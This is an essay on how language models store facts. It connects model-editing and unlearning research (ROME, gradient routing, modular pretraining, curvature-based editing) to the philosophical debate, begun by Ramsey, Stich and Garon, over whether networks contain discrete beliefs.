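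*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, by the philosopher David Freeborn, offers a broader explanation for the missing links. It argues that networks tend to learn a patchwork of solutions that each work for some inputs, because training finds these more easily than a general rule and there is little pressure to replace them once the answers are right. In one well-known case, a network learning addition with remainders first memorized its training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. It found a rule that covered every case only after much more training, with weight decay pushing it towards simpler solutions. Freeborn doesn't discuss editing, but if a model learned "Prince's sibling is Tyka" and "Tyka's sibling is Prince" as two unconnected facts, there would be no reason for one to change when an editor changes the other.

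The facts in such a patchwork can all share the same weights if their keys are orthogonal. So if editing one fact leaves a related fact unchanged, that is evidence that the model doesn't derive one from the other, but hardly any evidence that it stores them in different weights.

Unintended changes to other answers are better evidence that facts share weights. ROME edits a single matrix, so if another answer changes, the computation that produces it must use the edited weights. But the work of Hase and colleagues leaves open whether the fact behind that answer was stored there. It may be stored in other layers, and the edited layer's new output may outweigh it.

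This trade-off also makes better editors hard to design, since an update that reaches more facts tends to reach more of the wrong ones too. In Huang and colleagues' tests, closer keys meant more damage to facts that should not have changed. For facts that should have changed, moderately close keys helped, but very close ones could hurt if the facts needed different answers. AlphaEdit updated more of the implied facts than ROME did (66.8% against 60.5%) but also damaged more of the others (71.2% against 65.9%).

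Some editors improve both sides of this trade-off. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to find related facts, did better than ROME on both measures (68.2% and 54.5%). Huang and colleagues' own method works out in advance which neighbouring facts should change and which should not, then plans the new values together. It improved both measures by at least 7%. Both methods rely on a separate account of how the facts are related, so their success doesn't show that the model's own weights contain those relations.

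## Does shared storage mean that no part of a network holds a given belief?

If a model can store a fact in several layers, and an edit to one layer can override the rest, it's hard to say which part of the model holds its belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and perhaps no part does. The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some networks contain nothing that could count as a single belief. They concluded that if human memory works like those networks, then there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They took no position on whether human memory does work that way.

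### Sixteen propositions and four hidden units

We ordinarily assume that a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that a belief can have an effect on one occasion and none on another. In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler says he stayed at the hotel and came back on the train, so either belief could lead Clouseau to conclude that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about which one he used. A belief is functionally discrete if it can be gained, lost or used independently of others in this way.

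To show what the alternative might look like, Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The inputs coded a proposition such as "Dogs have fur", and the output was near 1 for true and near 0 for false. They trained it by backpropagation on ten true propositions and six false ones. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

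Each answer depended on many weights, and each weight contributed to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues therefore thought it made no sense to ask whether Network A's representation of "Dogs have fur" had contributed to a particular answer. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from Network A's, but the researchers could not identify any of the differences as the extra proposition. In a semantic network, an older kind of model that stores each proposition as a separate node, the added node is easy to identify.

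This comparison doesn't show what it would take to add a belief to Network A, because Network B came from a separate training run. The published input codes suggest that adding "Fish have eggs" would be easy. Eight input units code the subject and eight code the predicate. The code for "have eggs" turns on two predicate units that are off in all sixteen original propositions, so the eight connections from those units to the hidden layer have no effect on the original answers. One could set these connections so that "have eggs" affects the hidden units exactly as "have fins" does. Network A would then classify "Fish have eggs" as true and the same claim about dogs and cats as false. Its original answers would stay the same, and reversing the change would remove the new belief.

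"Dogs have fur" is a harder case. Its input code equals the code for "Dogs have fins" plus the code for "Dogs have fleas" minus the code for "Dogs have legs". In a linear network with no hidden layer, changing the output for "Dogs have fur" would therefore change the output for at least one of the other three. But Network A has a hidden layer and more adjustable weights than answers to preserve, so there may be a way to change this output without changing the other answers. Ramsey and colleagues didn't look for one.

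### Could the storage be discrete but hidden?

They considered an objection along these lines. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that someone inspecting the memory can't tell where any sentence is. The storage is still discrete, because a person who knew the system well enough could erase one sentence without changing the others. A network might also store propositions discretely, even if inspecting it doesn't reveal where they are.

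Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule this out, and that if anyone discovered such a system, their argument "would be seriously undermined". But they thought their critics had to show that hidden discrete storage was likely, not merely possible.

This concession suggests a test in which experimenters erase one item and check whether the others survive. The sentences in the word processor are separable by location, but the test only requires that some change to Henry's memory could remove one belief and leave the rest, which would be possible if his beliefs were separable by direction.

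Ramsey and colleagues rejected two other candidates for the belief that dogs have fur. The first was the pattern of hidden activity that the proposition produces, which lasts only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas people hold beliefs for years without thinking about them. The second was the network's disposition to produce that pattern. A disposition lasts, but all the dispositions in Network A depend on the same weights, and Ramsey and colleagues saw no way for one to be active in an inference while another was idle.

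Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that a belief can be a distinct cause without having its own part of the network. Geneticists can be right that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene has no discrete role in biochemistry. Psychologists could likewise treat a belief as one thing even if it corresponds to a complicated mixture of weights. Egan also cited a very simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

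Egan also points out that people rarely lose exactly one belief. Someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also stops believing that they unplugged something. A fair erasure test should therefore allow for the loss of other beliefs that follow from the erased one, much as a good edit has to change whatever the new belief implies.

Andy Clark proposed a way to identify which belief caused an action without finding any part of the network that holds it. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark counted a belief as the cause if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich replied that this test fails when another belief can take over. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without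 it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the train belief played no part.

The same difficulty affects experiments that delete parts of a network. If a model stores a fact in several layers, deleting one copy may not change the answer, even though the model had been using that copy. A deletion that changes an answer is therefore more informative than one that doesn't.

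By the time of this reply, Stich had also come to doubt the last step of the 1990 argument, which is that if common sense is wrong about how beliefs work, there are no beliefs. That step also requires a theory of how wrong a description can be and still refer to something real, and Stich suspected that no such theory is correct for cases like this. His doubt is about whether people have beliefs, so it doesn't affect the narrower question of whether one stored item can be removed from a network while the others stay.

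### Learning one thing at a time

In *Superpositional connectionism*, Clark answered a critic who had compared neural networks with ID3, a program that learns a tree of questions from examples. Clark agreed that networks aren't special just because they learn from statistics or break concepts into small features, since more conventional programs can do both. He thought networks really differed in their use of superposition, which shows mainly during learning and later training. Network A and a semantic network could give identical answers about dogs, cats and fish, but they would differ most clearly when someone tried to teach them another fact.

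People seem to learn new facts easily without relearning old ones. If we tell Henry where the keys are, he remembers, and we don't have to repeat everything else he knows. A research grant summary on Grantome describes this kind of learning as a threat to models of learning that use fully distributed networks.

If every weight can change whenever the network learns, training on one new item may alter any other answer, and the new item doesn't indicate which answers should stay the same. Giving each item its own weights would prevent this, but the network would lose its ability to generalize. Turning off generalization only for exceptions wouldn't work either, because it would require identifying in advance that penguins are exceptional birds and robins are not.

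Pseudorehearsal is a partial solution. A network that uses it appears from the outside to learn a single new item, as Henry does, but it also retrains on samples of its old behaviour. So a system that can learn one fact at a time doesn't necessarily store its facts discretely.

### Giving knowledge its own place

Some researchers now try to control where a network stores what it learns, so that they can later delete dangerous or private knowledge. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply some of the gradients for chosen examples by zero during backpropagation, so that these examples mainly train a designated region of the network. Deleting that region afterwards should remove what the network learned from those examples.

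Cloud and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens connected with virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model had clearly been using them for much more than virology. They then briefly trained the model on ordinary text, followed by two virology examples. This left the loss 0.18 above its original level on virology and only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The increase on virology was almost as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the deletion had removed broader knowledge of the subject.

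Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found a similar problem when they let repeated stories train only certain neurons. The model learned general language less well, and deleting those neurons increasingly harmed its general ability as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, in which the two groups of neurons learn from different examples but come to depend on each other because both are always active. Training items in separate weights therefore does not ensure that they can be separated by location, because other items may still use those weights.

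Later methods also train the rest of the network to work without the designated region. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia. In each layer, training on articles labelled as biology could adjust only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. They switched these parts off for a tenth of the other articles. After they deleted the parts, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than a model that had never trained on any, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology.

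They then retrained the model to see how quickly it recovered. It took 350 steps to match an ordinary model, while a model that had biology removed after training by a standard unlearning method took 50. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps. By this test of savings, very little knowledge of biology had survived the deletion.

However, the method reduced the model's general knowledge to that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. The model was also worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment than one trained on everything except biology articles.

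Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small removable module to each layer for every subject they may want to delete. They first tested this on children's stories, with separate modules for four of the 48 topics. With a topic's module on, the model did about as well on that topic as a fully trained ordinary model. With the module off, it did only as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A separate model that had never seen the topic did slightly better, matching an ordinary model 65% of the way through. Most of the ability that remained with the module off therefore probably came from general knowledge of stories, not from knowledge of the topic that had leaked into the shared weights. Network A could similarly work out that cats have legs from what it had learned about other animals.

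The results also held for more realistic subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) and in models with up to 5 billion weights. In each case, one model with removable modules nearly matched separate models trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted ability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. They measured only how well the models predicted text, which may not fully capture what the models could do.

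### Six million articles in shared neurons

A module for every subject is practical, but a module for every fact or document would make a model enormous. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, avoided this by letting documents share neurons in different combinations. They trained a model with about a billion weights on roughly 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 neurons in the pool are active.

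Each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles, but two articles share only one or two of their hundred neurons on average. Kanerva's sparse distributed memory also stores items in shared locations, with little overlap between any two items.

Facts found in many articles tend to end up in the neurons that are always active, because many articles reinforce them. A fact from a single article gets less reinforcement there, and training on other articles keeps disturbing it. Training on other articles disturbs the article's own combination of neurons much less, so that combination learns the fact first. Once the model can predict the fact, little error is left for the always-active neurons to learn from.

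To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues leave its combination switched off and use that of the most similar article instead. They tested 200 facts that appeared in several articles and 200 that appeared in only one. The model kept the shared facts and lost most of the others. A model retrained without the article could also predict the single-article facts that survived, presumably from related knowledge. When Ghosal and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods instead, the model lost related facts from other articles about as fast as it lost the target facts.

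This is the kind of case Egan had in mind, on a much larger scale than Forster and Saidel's network. One item can be removed while the others stay, even though the neurons that hold it also hold thousands of others. But each item is a whole article, and the separation depends on a list of combinations that the designers supplied. Someone also has to specify which combination the model should use. The case shows that a trained network can have functionally discrete contents, but not that networks develop them without help.

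### Searching ordinary models

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, applied something close to the erasure test to models trained in the usual way. They took facts such as the capital of France and asked about each in several forms, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each combination of fact and form, they trained a mask that selects a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons. The training favoured sets that met three conditions:

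- Switching the set off makes the model get that fact wrong in that form.
- Copying the set's activity from a normal run into a run where the subject's name is missing restores the right answer.
- Neither intervention affects other facts in the same form, or the same fact in other forms.

Elhelo and colleagues found such sets in all four models they examined. In a model with 7 billion weights, switching off a set for the official languages of countries reduced accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, depending on the form of the question. Accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other forms, fell by no more than 8%. The tests used new wordings and included some other facts that had played no part in the search.

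Parts of an ordinary model can be specific to one fact, which gives some support to the critics of 1990. But the result also fits poorly with the common-sense picture of belief. If Henry believes that Paris is the capital of France, we expect the same belief to produce his answer however we put the question. In these models, a deletion can spoil the answer to an open question and leave the multiple-choice answer almost intact. Elhelo and colleagues followed a model through its training and found that it also acquired the forms separately. In 48% of the cases where it already knew a fact in one form and could handle another form in general, it still couldn't give the fact in the second form.

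In one experiment that bears directly on the Clouseau example, they compared a model's immediate answers with its answers after reasoning in writing. When they switched off the set for the question's own form, the model lost answers that written reasoning largely restored. But switching off the sets for other forms harmed written reasoning more than immediate answers. The model apparently used those sets more when it reasoned in writing, so it makes sense to ask which stored items were active on a given occasion.

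These findings are limited because the comparison facts came from the same small collections, such as other countries and their languages, so the selected neurons may also contribute to knowledge outside them. Searches of this kind are also hard to check, because nobody knows where an ordinary model keeps a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) provides models in which the location is known. It divides invented personal profiles into six groups and trains a separate set of weights on each, with no overlap between sets. Researchers can then measure whether a method for removing three of the groups changes the right weights.

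Separating memorized text from general ability has proved harder. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal and colleagues trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 more that they repeated 128 times. The repeated stories ended in random tokens in one version and were ordinary stories in another. They then tried to find and delete the neurons responsible for the memorized text. Deleting the random strings did relatively little damage to the model's general language ability, but deleting the ordinary stories did more. They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent memorizes such text by reusing features that support general ability, even when unused directions are available.

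Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for directions in weight space instead of neurons. They estimated the curvature of the model's loss in each direction, averaged over a large sample of text. This curvature is high for directions that many inputs rely on and low for those that matter only for a few memorized passages. They then removed the low-curvature directions from three layers of a model with 7 billion weights.

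| Ability (results from Merullo and colleagues) | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Memorized passages could therefore largely be separated from reasoning by direction, but much less so from facts and arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model worked through every step as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Common facts, such as a country's largest city, mostly survived. Accuracy fell more on rare facts, by 78% for the heads of companies. Facts and arithmetic seem to rely partly on directions that few other tasks use, but the edit removed thousands of these directions together, so it doesn't show whether one fact can be removed without losing others.

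### When a part's job depends on the rest

These results seem to fall between discrete and holistic storage. In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon described such an intermediate case, which he called near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts interact with one another much less than the components within each part do. Over short periods, each part behaves almost independently, but the weak interactions between parts matter in the long run. Elhelo and colleagues' figures resemble this pattern, with large effects on the target and small ones elsewhere. The small effects could still add up, as they do over thousands of edits.

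The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson built on Simon's idea in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Scientists often explain a system by dividing its work into tasks and then locating the part that performs each one. This works well if each part does much the same thing whatever the others do, but less well in what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system, where the organization of the whole helps determine what each part does. Co-adapted neurons are an example. Ghosal and colleagues knew exactly which neurons the repeated stories had trained, but that didn't tell them what the rest of the network would lose without those neurons.

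An integrated system can still have parts with identifiable functions. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston (2019) criticizes an inference made in biology and neuroscience, that if a part's function changes with its context, nobody can explain the system by assigning functions to its parts. Burnston argues that this context-dependence rules out only atomism, the view that each part has a function one can describe with little reference to the rest of the system. A part can have different functions in different contexts, and researchers can still assign functions to parts within each context.

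Ramsey and colleagues similarly inferred that because each weight serves many propositions, nothing in the network represents any one of them. A neuron in the Wikipedia model serves about 75,000 articles, so it has no fixed subject. But when the other 99 neurons in a combination are also active, it helps to recall one particular article.

Burnston's account doesn't fully answer their point about beliefs that last for years. Henry believes that the keys are in the refrigerator even when he is asleep and nothing provides a context. In the Wikipedia model, the weights and the rule that assigns neurons to each title persist, so one can say what the model has stored about an article even while it isn't running. Nobody wrote such a rule for an ordinary language model. If one exists, researchers have to discover it fact by fact, and Elhelo and colleagues' search suggests that it would also have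 to specify how the question is asked.
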